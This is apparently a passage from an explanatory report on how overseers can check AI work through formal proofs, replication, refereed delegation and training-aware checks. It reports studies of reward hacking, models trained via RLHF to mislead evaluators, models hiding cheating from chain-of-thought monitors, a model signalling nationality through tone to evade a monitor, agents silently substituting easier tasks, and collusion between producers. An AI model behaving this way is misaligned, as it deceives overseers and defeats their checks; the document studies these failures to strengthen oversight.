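Lean code does not always cover a paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think it did.

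For many of the remaining theorems, nobody had systematically asked all four questions by mid-November. Buzzard has no reason to think the code would fail, and anyone with the skill and equipment can test it, but someone has to decide which results are worth the effort. Buzzard looked at 30 papers in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

### Correct but not understood

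The mathematician Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof by reading it, considers the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says no human understands it yet. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

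An overseer who needs only the theorem can use it without an explanation of the proof, but one who wants to extend the method, or judge whether it would work on another problem, needs that explanation. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a project on the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. The company Math, Inc. used AI to generate a Lean proof before the project's team had finished its own. The team found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than it was worth and went back to writing its own version, still with AI's help.

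The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also requires more than a successful check. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute will consider a prize only after the solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

### Software and claims about the world

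A proof assistant can also check software if someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Some specifications are short. A presentation by Lean (2026) includes one for a data-compression program, which requires that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, as long as it fits within a size limit. An overseer can understand this specification without reading the program. But a compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would also satisfy it, because it does not require the compressed data to be smaller.

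The same problem could arise with the data pipeline. Suppose the overseer wants a proof that the pipeline neither loses nor adds records, and an AI writes this as "records out minus records in equals 0". In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below 0, so 990 − 1,000 is 0. The AI could give a valid proof for a pipeline that loses records. The overseer could catch the mistake by testing the specification on a pipeline built to drop ten records.

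Amazon already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what, and Microsoft uses it to verify some of its cryptographic code. But a proof covers only part of a working system. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by Cryspen, a company that specialises in formal verification. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both can be right if the vulnerabilities were in code that the proofs did not cover, so an overseer needs to ask which code the proofs cover.

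A formal proof about the world can only show what follows from its assumptions. Lean could prove that the new pipeline reads every date correctly if customers in certain countries write the day first, but not that they do, or that errors fell from 4% of records to 3%. A claim stated mathematically still needs evidence. This would hold even if Miranda, who is optimistic about how far formal methods can go, is right that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically. If an AI proved that a diet is healthy given ten assumptions about the body, the overseer would still need someone to test those assumptions on people.

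## What can be learned by reproducing the result independently?

An overseer can also give the task to a second producer and compare the two results. This works for claims about the world, which proof assistants cannot settle, and the overseer does not have to follow either producer's reasoning. If the results agree, the strength of that evidence depends on what the second producer reused from the first and how likely the two are to make the same mistakes.

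### Four degrees of replication

The AI that changed the data pipeline reported that errors fell from 4% of records to 3%. A second producer can repeat as much or as little of that work as the overseer wants.

| Degree | What the second producer does | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Runs the AI's code on the same records | An invented figure, a copying mistake or a result that depends on one machine | A fault in the code |
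| Reanalyse the data | Writes its own program to count errors in the same records | A fault in how the AI counted | An unusually easy sample |
| Repeat the experiment | Follows the AI's description, using new records | A lucky sample | A poor choice of what to measure |
| Answer the question afresh | Finds its own way to learn whether fewer customers get a wrong bill | A flaw in the AI's whole approach | A mistake that both producers make |

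Suppose the new code drops the hardest records without reporting it, and the AI counted errors only in the rest. A rerun would give 3% again, but a second producer that starts from the original input records would find that some are missing. If the AI tried 40 useless changes and reported the one that scored best by chance, both a rerun and a reanalysis would reproduce its figure. A second producer that tested that change on enough new records would find an error rate close to 4%.

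A more thorough replication can expose more kinds of mistake, but a mismatch is harder to interpret. If rerunning the AI's code gives 38 errors where the AI reported 30, the AI's report is wrong or the code behaves differently on the two machines. If a fresh study finds no change in how many customers get a wrong bill where the AI reported one, the AI or whoever ran the new study may be mistaken, or they may have measured different things.

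Psychologists ran into the same difficulty. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, made up of 270 researchers, repeated 100 published psychology experiments with new participants. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects were about half as large on average. Peer reviewers had read all the original papers without catching the problem. One likely cause, similar to the 40 changes to the pipeline, is that researchers and journals favoured significant results and left many others unpublished. But Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected in 2016 that some replications had used different populations or procedures, so a failed replication did not prove that the original finding was false.

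### The cost of doing the work again

Reproducing a result normally takes as much effort as producing it, so replication starts with no verification asymmetry. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each write their own version of the same missile-defence program. The students spent about 48 hours each on average, so a second version took about another 48. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing a program. That makes the first version cheaper too, so a second still costs about as much as the first. But if an AI does the replication, the overseer may spend only a few minutes on it.

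A second producer can save effort if it knows what the first one found. If the AI tried 40 changes to the pipeline before one worked, the second producer needs to test only that one. It can also repeat a smaller version of the work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, using the experiment in each paper that needs the fewest resources but still supports the main claim.

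Spot checks save more work, but they are reliable only for common faults. Suppose an AI has labelled 10,000 records and the overseer has a random sample of 300 relabelled. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the check has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. But if only one label is wrong, the chance of catching it is 3%, and raising that to 95% would require relabelling 9,500 records. Spot checks therefore suit work in which a few mistakes do little harm. They are a poor way to check a proof, which a single wrong step can invalidate.

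### Settling a dispute between two producers

When two producers disagree, the overseer may be able to find out who is wrong without repeating the work. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum published a method for this, called refereed delegation, in 2011. *Refereed Learning* (2025) credits them and later researchers with showing that a referee with little computing power can delegate any computation to untrusted servers, as long as one is honest.

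Suppose two AIs run the same error-counting program on the same 10,000 records, in the same order, and report different totals. The overseer asks both for their running total after record 5,000. If these match, the overseer searches the second half of the records, and otherwise the first half. By repeatedly halving the range this way, the overseer needs at most 14 questions to find a record before which the running totals match and after which they differ. The overseer then checks that record to see which AI counted it wrongly.

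A dishonest producer could change its account of the computation as the questions arrive. To prevent this, the protocol in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) requires each party to commit in advance to a short digital fingerprint of its whole computation. The referee can then check every later answer against that fingerprint. *SafeComp* (2020) describes a similar game in TrueBit, a system in which a program on a blockchain acts as the referee.

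This search works because an honest producer has carried out every step and knows the right total at each point. The debate over a 1,000-digit number failed because the critic had to guess which half of the range contained a divisor. But the search needs a fixed program in which each step determines the next. Two AIs that answer a research question afresh will take different routes, so they will have no shared steps to compare. The search also needs one producer to have made no mistakes. If both have made some, the overseer learns only which producer was wrong about one record.

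A disagreement between two results can be useful even if it is never resolved. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. An overseer can likewise reject work that a second producer contradicts, though this will also discard some good work.

### When both producers make the same mistake

If two producers give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. This is a serious problem for an overseer whose AI does work no person could do, because only another AI can reproduce it, and the two AIs' errors may be correlated.

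Suppose two AIs each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two AIs each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, both will be wrong on 1% of questions when their errors are independent, and on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree, so an overseer who accepts an answer whenever the second AI confirms it would accept 10% of the first AI's wrong answers in the independent case and 55% in the correlated one. Of the answers on which both AIs agreed, 1.2% would be wrong in the first case and 6% in the second.

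Separately written programs can fail on the same tests more often than chance would predict, though engineers once hoped their failures would be independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 programs and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests. On a further million tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their separate failure rates would predict, and eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

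Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry. A program can decide whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, obtaining 48 working programs in three programming languages from several developers' models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs had the same error. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the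 points form an obtuse triangle. Using different languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same tests.

Agreement still had some value. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, one very unreliable program produced more than half of all single-program failures, and two better programs could always outvote it. Voting did almost nothing to correct the shared geometry error, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

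### Shared errors among language models

Agreement between two independent producers should be stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because they would rarely make the same mistake. Language models, however, often make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, rather than the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

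Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers' measure subtracts that expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the yes-or-no example, the AIs with correlated errors agree 91% of the time and independent ones would agree 82% of the time, so the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

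Newer models show error correlations close to the one in the example. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as they would if they were independent. The correlation may be different for replication, because these models judged work rather than reproducing it. Three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.42 on the same material, so choosing models from different companies did not make the errors more independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some likely reasons why models from different companies make the same errors: companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks.

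An overseer could choose a weaker model to reproduce the result, because its errors are likely to differ from the first model's. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading and weaker models correlated at only 0.07. But the weaker models were right 66% of the time, and a mixed group of 11 models did slightly worse by majority vote than the three leading models alone.

Having more models reproduce a result helps less than one might expect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates contained about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of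 the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but an overseer who didn't know the law could not have told which one.

A low average correlation also does not rule out a mistake that every model makes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

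### Can AI agents reproduce research?

A second producer also has to be good enough to do the work. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code, and the best agent earned about 21% of the available marks. Agents have since become much better at the easiest degree of replication, which is rerunning code that is already known to work. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, which tests this ability.

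Their own benchmark uses 100 papers from a 2025 conference and shows how success falls as the agent has to do more itself:

| What the paper's authors released | What the agent has to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run it | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model again | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper's description | 15% |

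These figures understate what the best agents can do, because three of the four agents used open-weight models and none used a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. As a rough comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code.

Stronger models also struggle outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry, optics and antenna design. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59% of the marks, but fully reproduced only 13 results (14%). On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents succeeded. The agents were better at building and running simulations than at showing that the output supported the paper's claim. In one optics task, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for running the simulation but only 42% for validating the result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*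 (2026) warns that many poor results on such tests come from older models, but PaperBenchX included leading models from autumn 2026.

A failed replication is weak evidence that the original result is unsound if the agent often fails to reproduce sound results. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of sound results and wrongly confirms 2% of unsound ones, and the overseer thinks a result has a 50% chance of being sound. If the agent confirms the result, that chance rises to 0.41/0.43, or about 95%. If the agent fails to reproduce it, the chance falls only to 0.59/(0.59 + 0.98), or about 38%. An overseer who rejected everything the agent could not reproduce would reject 59% of sound results.

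The agent may also change the experiment without saying so. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents carry out machine-learning research. In one, the agent had to train a system that combined two published methods. When training ran into time limits, it switched to a simpler, more familiar design. The agents used models from 2025, and current ones may do this less. But if two producers fall back on the same familiar design, their results may agree even though neither did the experiment the overseer asked for.

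### The records that a rerun needs

Even the simplest replication needs more than the code. Many programs use random numbers, so the second producer needs the seed, the value from which the program generates those numbers, to repeat a run exactly. An execution trace, a log of what the program did, lets the overseer match a reported figure to the run that produced it.

Developers often don't release seeds and traces. *Autonomous Research Agents*, by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (August 2026), surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of research. Code was available for 20 of them, but seeds or traces for only nine. The survey did not test whether the code works. Most of its entries rest on one person's reading, though a second reader agreed on 90% of a sample when recording what developers had released. An overseer who assigns the task is better placed than an outside reader because they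 can require seeds and traces before the work begins.

A perfect rerun can still reproduce a bad result. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent may replace the task with an easier one without saying so, and the code for the easier task will run without trouble. The overseer can guard against this by setting the data, the measure and the standard for success in advance.

### Shared faults, leaked answers and collusion

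Two producers are not independent if both rely on the same faulty data or tool. If the file of correct customer records contains errors, everyone who uses it will miscount in the same way. Some social scientists use language models in place of human participants, and Ding and colleagues cite replication audits in which the simulated effects had the right direction but were too large. Repeating the simulation would reproduce the exaggeration, and only a comparison with real people would reveal it. Changing the data and tools as well as the producer reduces this risk, much as mathematicians run several independent proof checkers on one proof.

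An agent that knows the expected answer can copy it or keep adjusting its work until the answer appears. Salunkhe and colleagues give zero to any run that reports a number copied from the paper. Wu and colleagues delete the agent's output, run its code again without internet access and score only what that run produces. Neither precaution removes what a model learned in training. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that agents had more trouble with recent papers, and suggests this may be partly because the agents' training data contained less about those papers. An agent that reproduces a famous older result may therefore be partly recalling it.

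A second producer who isn't shown the original answer can't use it to save effort. The overseer can often compromise by sharing the method but not the result. In the pipeline example, the overseer could tell the second producer which change to test without revealing that errors supposedly fell to 3%. When the answer is a witness, such as the factors of 8051, the overseer doesn't need to keep it secret because they can check it directly.

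Collusion defeats refereed delegation, which needs at least one honest producer. Two AIs might collude by passing messages, for example in shared files. The overseer can make this harder by keeping them apart. But copies of one model might not need messages, because if the model tends to hide a certain kind of fault, its copy probably does too. Competition can help if each producer gains by exposing the other. According to *Refereed Learning*, one commercial system already uses a refereed protocol to give competing parties a reason to be truthful.

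The overseer can test for both collusion and correlated errors by planting mistakes. If the second producer confirms 11 of 20 planted wrong results, its false pass rate for mistakes of that kind is probably near 55%. Very low rates are much harder to establish. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. Ruling out a very rare joint failure could take millions of trials, and the overseer would need to know the right answer to each.

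## What happens when an AI is trained to pass each kind of check?

An overseer can plant mistakes to measure how often a check accepts an AI's bad work, but that rate may no longer hold if a developer then trains the AI on the same check. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. If passing a check earns the reward, training favours any work that passes, including bad work. Scoring well without doing what the developer meant to reward is called reward hacking. An overseer who never trains a model can still face this problem, because the developer may already have trained it to pass tests or win human approval.

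### How training changes the false pass rate

In the earlier example, half of the work was good and the check had a false pass rate of 5%, so work that passed had a 95% chance of being good. If training raises the false pass rate to 50% and changes nothing else, that chance falls to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.25), or about 66%.

A pass can be worth at least as much after the false pass rate rises, because training can also improve the work. Suppose training removes the kinds of work that failed the original check and leaves the rest in the same proportions. Now 95% of the AI's work is good, and every bad piece passes. The overseer has a much better AI, but the check no longer separates its good work from its bad.

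The danger is greater when fooling the check is easier than doing the task. If a model solves 2% of very hard tasks properly and fools the check on another 10%, five of every six rewarded attempts are ones that fooled the check, and training will mostly reinforce those. A check that works well on easy tasks can therefore do harm when a developer uses it to train a model on hard ones.

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents exploit the scoring of research tasks but did not train them to do so. Reading the submission missed 33 of the 505 confirmed exploits, and 12 of those 33 also passed a reading of the full record. An independent rerun missed 38 of the 505. A developer who rewarded agents for passing one of these checks would reward the exploits that check missed.

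### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

A developer can train a model on mathematics by rewarding it for a correct final answer (outcome supervision) or for each correct step (process supervision). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on primary-school problems. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong.

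The models' reasoning differed more than their answers. Uesato and colleagues counted how often a model's reasoning contained a mistake when its final answer was correct. The rate was 12.4% for the best model that had learned from final answers and seen only five worked solutions, and 3.8% for the best model trained on steps. These figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The rates fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if only mistakes that both raters noticed are counted, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if mistakes that either rater noticed are counted.

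Rewarding answers also worked better when done indirectly. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its scores matched human judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the correctness of the answers. Training on these scores reduced reasoning mistakes to 5.5%, though the researchers warn that this may be specific to their set of problems.

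Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more human labour. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the labels to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, but labelling steps also worked better in a smaller experiment with identical data.

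Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with either reward model. Their experiment therefore supports using step labels to judge existing solutions, but it doesn't test how accurate such a judge would be once a model had been trained to score well with it.

Developers nevertheless came to rely mainly on outcomes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, depend heavily on outcome-based reinforcement learning. This training rewards the model for its answer and changes the chain of thought only because some reasoning leads to rewarded answers more often.

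Reasoning takes more work to check than results. A program can compare millions of final answers with an answer key, but *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that labeling steps requires an expert to evaluate every step of every attempt or a formal verifier to check each inference. A developer can train a reward model to imitate the expert, but the AI may then learn to write steps that the reward model wrongly approves, whereas the correct answer to a sum stays the same however long training lasts.

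A model's answers may therefore have improved more than its explanations. Korbak and colleagues warn that chains of thought could drift from readable English if developers greatly expand outcome training. But pure outcome training has an advantage for someone who reads the work record, since it doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

### Training on human approval

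When work has no answer key, developers often collect people's judgements, train a reward model to imitate them, and then train the AI to score well with that model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects the people who later check the AI's work.

Wen and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students experienced in Python to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after training. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated false pass rates only on questions that the model got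 wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | False pass rate before | False pass rate after | Rise in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Score from a model of careful human judges | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Questions | Score from a model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

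Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Suppose half the programs had been correct and the students had approved 95% of those. A program they approved would then have had a 76% chance of being correct before training, but only a 66% chance after it.

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. The programs often passed all the tests the students wrote. The students tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests.

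The evaluators had limited time, and an overseer with an afternoon might catch more. The models were also much weaker than current ones. But a further experiment by Wen and colleagues supports their explanation. When they rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval that people, or a model of them, would also give to bad work, not from reinforcement learning alone.

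### Penalising suspicious reasoning

If a developer penalises chains of thought that mention cheating, an AI can earn more by hiding its cheating than by working honestly. Suppose it can solve 40% of coding tasks honestly and pass all of them by cheating. A pass earns 1, and a monitor subtracts 1 if the chain of thought mentions cheating. Honest work then earns 0.4 on average, open cheating earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1.

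In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising models for expressing bad intentions in their chain of thought taught them to hide those intentions while they continued to misbehave. Later studies have also found that training against a monitor can make reasoning harder to monitor.

A developer can create this pressure without meaning to. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed some chains of thought to the training signal for several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Korbak and colleagues describe less direct routes. Training a model to write agreeable answers may also make its reasoning more agreeable, because the same weights produce both. If developers use chains of thought to find and fix faults in their training tasks, the remaining faults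 will tend to be ones that models exploit without mentioning them.

OpenAI has found that models struggle to control their chain of thought deliberately, even when they know someone is monitoring it. This reduces the concern that a model could choose to hide its reasoning during a task. It is less reassuring about training, which can favour uninformative reasoning without the model choosing to hide anything.

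A mistake in the outcome reward can make the chain of thought uninformative, even without a penalty on the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked for code that passed every test but rewarded code that passed only some. In the third, the models had to score two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favoured responses by Gemini over those by Claude.

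By the end of training, models trained on the faulty reward followed it in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct one. A monitor that read the chains of thought flagged only 18% of the cases in which models exploited the faulty reward. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long, although the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit.

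These faults were unusually blatant, and an overseer could catch the long answers by counting words. Reading the reasoning would matter more where no such test exists. Yan and Hewitt suggest that developers use another model to infer from past attempts what the reward really favours, then include that description in the task during training. Models trained this way discussed the faulty reward more openly, and the monitoring score rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

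Developers may sometimes have good reason to reward or penalise reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that some forms of process supervision might make models reason more safely and might help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. However, the chain of thought then gives the overseer weaker evidence.

### Approval given in advance

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method that tries to stop an AI from learning plans whose steps look harmless separately but cheat in combination. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in when the overseer gives approval and what training does with it:

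1. The AI takes one step, such as writing tests for a program.
2. The overseer rates the step for its immediate quality and for how useful they expect it to be later, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training makes that step more or less likely according to this rating alone.
4. The AI takes the next step, such as writing the program, and the rating of that step has no effect on how training treats the first.

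Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and all the rewards that follow, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ (often giving less weight to later ones). MONA credits it with rᴵ + rᴬ, the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval.

Suppose an AI writes tests and then a program, and the overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, giving 0.9 to both simple and thorough ones. The program passes all the simple tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the overseer's score, so simple tests earn 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and thorough tests earn 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, and the AI learns to write simple tests. Under MONA, both earn 0.9, so the AI has no incentive to write easier tests. An overseer who foresees that thorough tests will be more useful can rate them higher.

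Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, which they had told to program badly so that training had something to improve. The model earned more reward with ordinary training than with MONA, but its programs did worse on better tests that it had not seen. Both methods used the same ratings, so the difference came from how each method used them.

In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

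With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 a year favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it described her as having very little disposable income. The monitor rarely flagged the summaries. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without using it.

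Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still used tone instead, so the hidden signal did not depend on the penalty. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third experiment was a simple grid game. The AI is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects this, but the AI can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed data from a version of this game that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The AI cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA it never cheated, and it played as intended 99.9% of the time.

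That version of MONA used nearly ideal approval, computed from a known good way to play. When Heath used approval from a trained model instead, the AI still didn't cheat in his best run, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it had probably learned very little. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether imperfect approval would prevent cheating in a more capable AI.

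Approval also has to be independent of results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and rated the summary by how that decision turned out. The model again learned to convey nationality. The overseer can still accept or reject finished work by its results, as long as the developer keeps those results out of the training reward.

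MONA lowers performance when the outcome reward is accurate but the overseer can't see a good strategy's value in advance, as with Move 37. It also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, so a model can still gain by making a step look better than it is, as in Wen and colleagues' study. The overseer therefore must divide the work into steps small enough to judge, which may take more time than one person has.

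Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for AI systems more capable than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems, whose failures developers could usually detect and correct. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which can leave behind the bacteria that resist it.

### Rewarding agreement

A developer without an answer key can also reward two models for giving the same answer. Suppose each model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, with the rest scattered. The wrong answer then gets more reward because it is more likely to match the other model's answer. If each round of training multiplies an answer's frequency by its chance of a match, the odds in favour of the wrong answer grow from 45:40 to about 43:1 after five rounds, and the models almost always agree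 on the wrong answer.

A second model with different weaknesses can have the opposite effect. If it gives the right answer 60% of the time and the first model's most common mistake only 5% of the time, the first model will be rewarded far more often if it switches to the right answer. Rewarding agreement can therefore correct errors that the models don't share, but it reinforces shared errors, which are common among language models.

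Researchers have mostly tested a simpler version, in which one model answers a question many times and earns a reward when an answer matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues mathematically that this pushes the model towards whichever answer it already gives most often. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) similarly describes a competition between the leading answers. The risk of reinforcing a wrong answer is greatest on hard questions, where *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong much more often.

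*From the Inside Out* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on majority votes became consistent faster than one trained on correct answers, but the extra consistency did not make it more accurate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small model trained on science questions learned to answer 0 to every question. In one example, its reasoning correctly found that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it gave 0 as the final answer. It earned full reward because all its attempts agreed.

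Majority rewards can improve a model at first, before it learns to exploit them, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when they can replace verification and notes that the question is still open. Even where majority rewards work, an overseer cannot treat the resulting agreement as independent confirmation, because training produced it.

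Rewarding one AI for correctly judging another's work causes a related problem, because the judge can drift towards accepting work without evidence. *PROVE* (2026) studies agents that should reject another agent's work if it comes without evidence. If 86% of the work is correct, and a right judgement scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, accepting everything scores 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 on average, while rejecting everything scores −0.72. The agents can drift just from seeing this feedback, even if nobody retrains them.

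A heavier penalty for accepting bad work could reverse this. But at 86%, the penalty for each wrong acceptance would have to rise from 1 to more than 11 before rejection became the better choice, and the right penalty changes as the models improve. *PROVE* warns that with such large penalties, rare events would dominate the training signal.

Peer prediction, an alternative to rewarding simple agreement, scores an answer by how informative it is about other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that this rewards honest answers if the participants start with the same beliefs about how likely different answers are, or if the group is large and diverse enough. One overseer with two similar models may meet neither condition. Even two honest models can share a mistake, so a developer also needs evidence from outside the models. *Tool Verification for Test-Time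 Reinforcement Learning* uses such evidence by giving more weight in the vote to answers that a software tool has verified.

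## Which checks should one overseer use, and what if none works well?

An overseer with only a few hours cannot use every method on every piece of work, and the AI's training may already have weakened some of the methods. The overseer can usually rule out the unsuitable ones from a few facts about the task, before looking at the work in detail.

### Five questions, in order

1. Is a mistake reversible? If it is, the overseer can try the result on a small scale and go back to the old version if it fails. If it isn't, they have to test the result on a copy or decide without using it.
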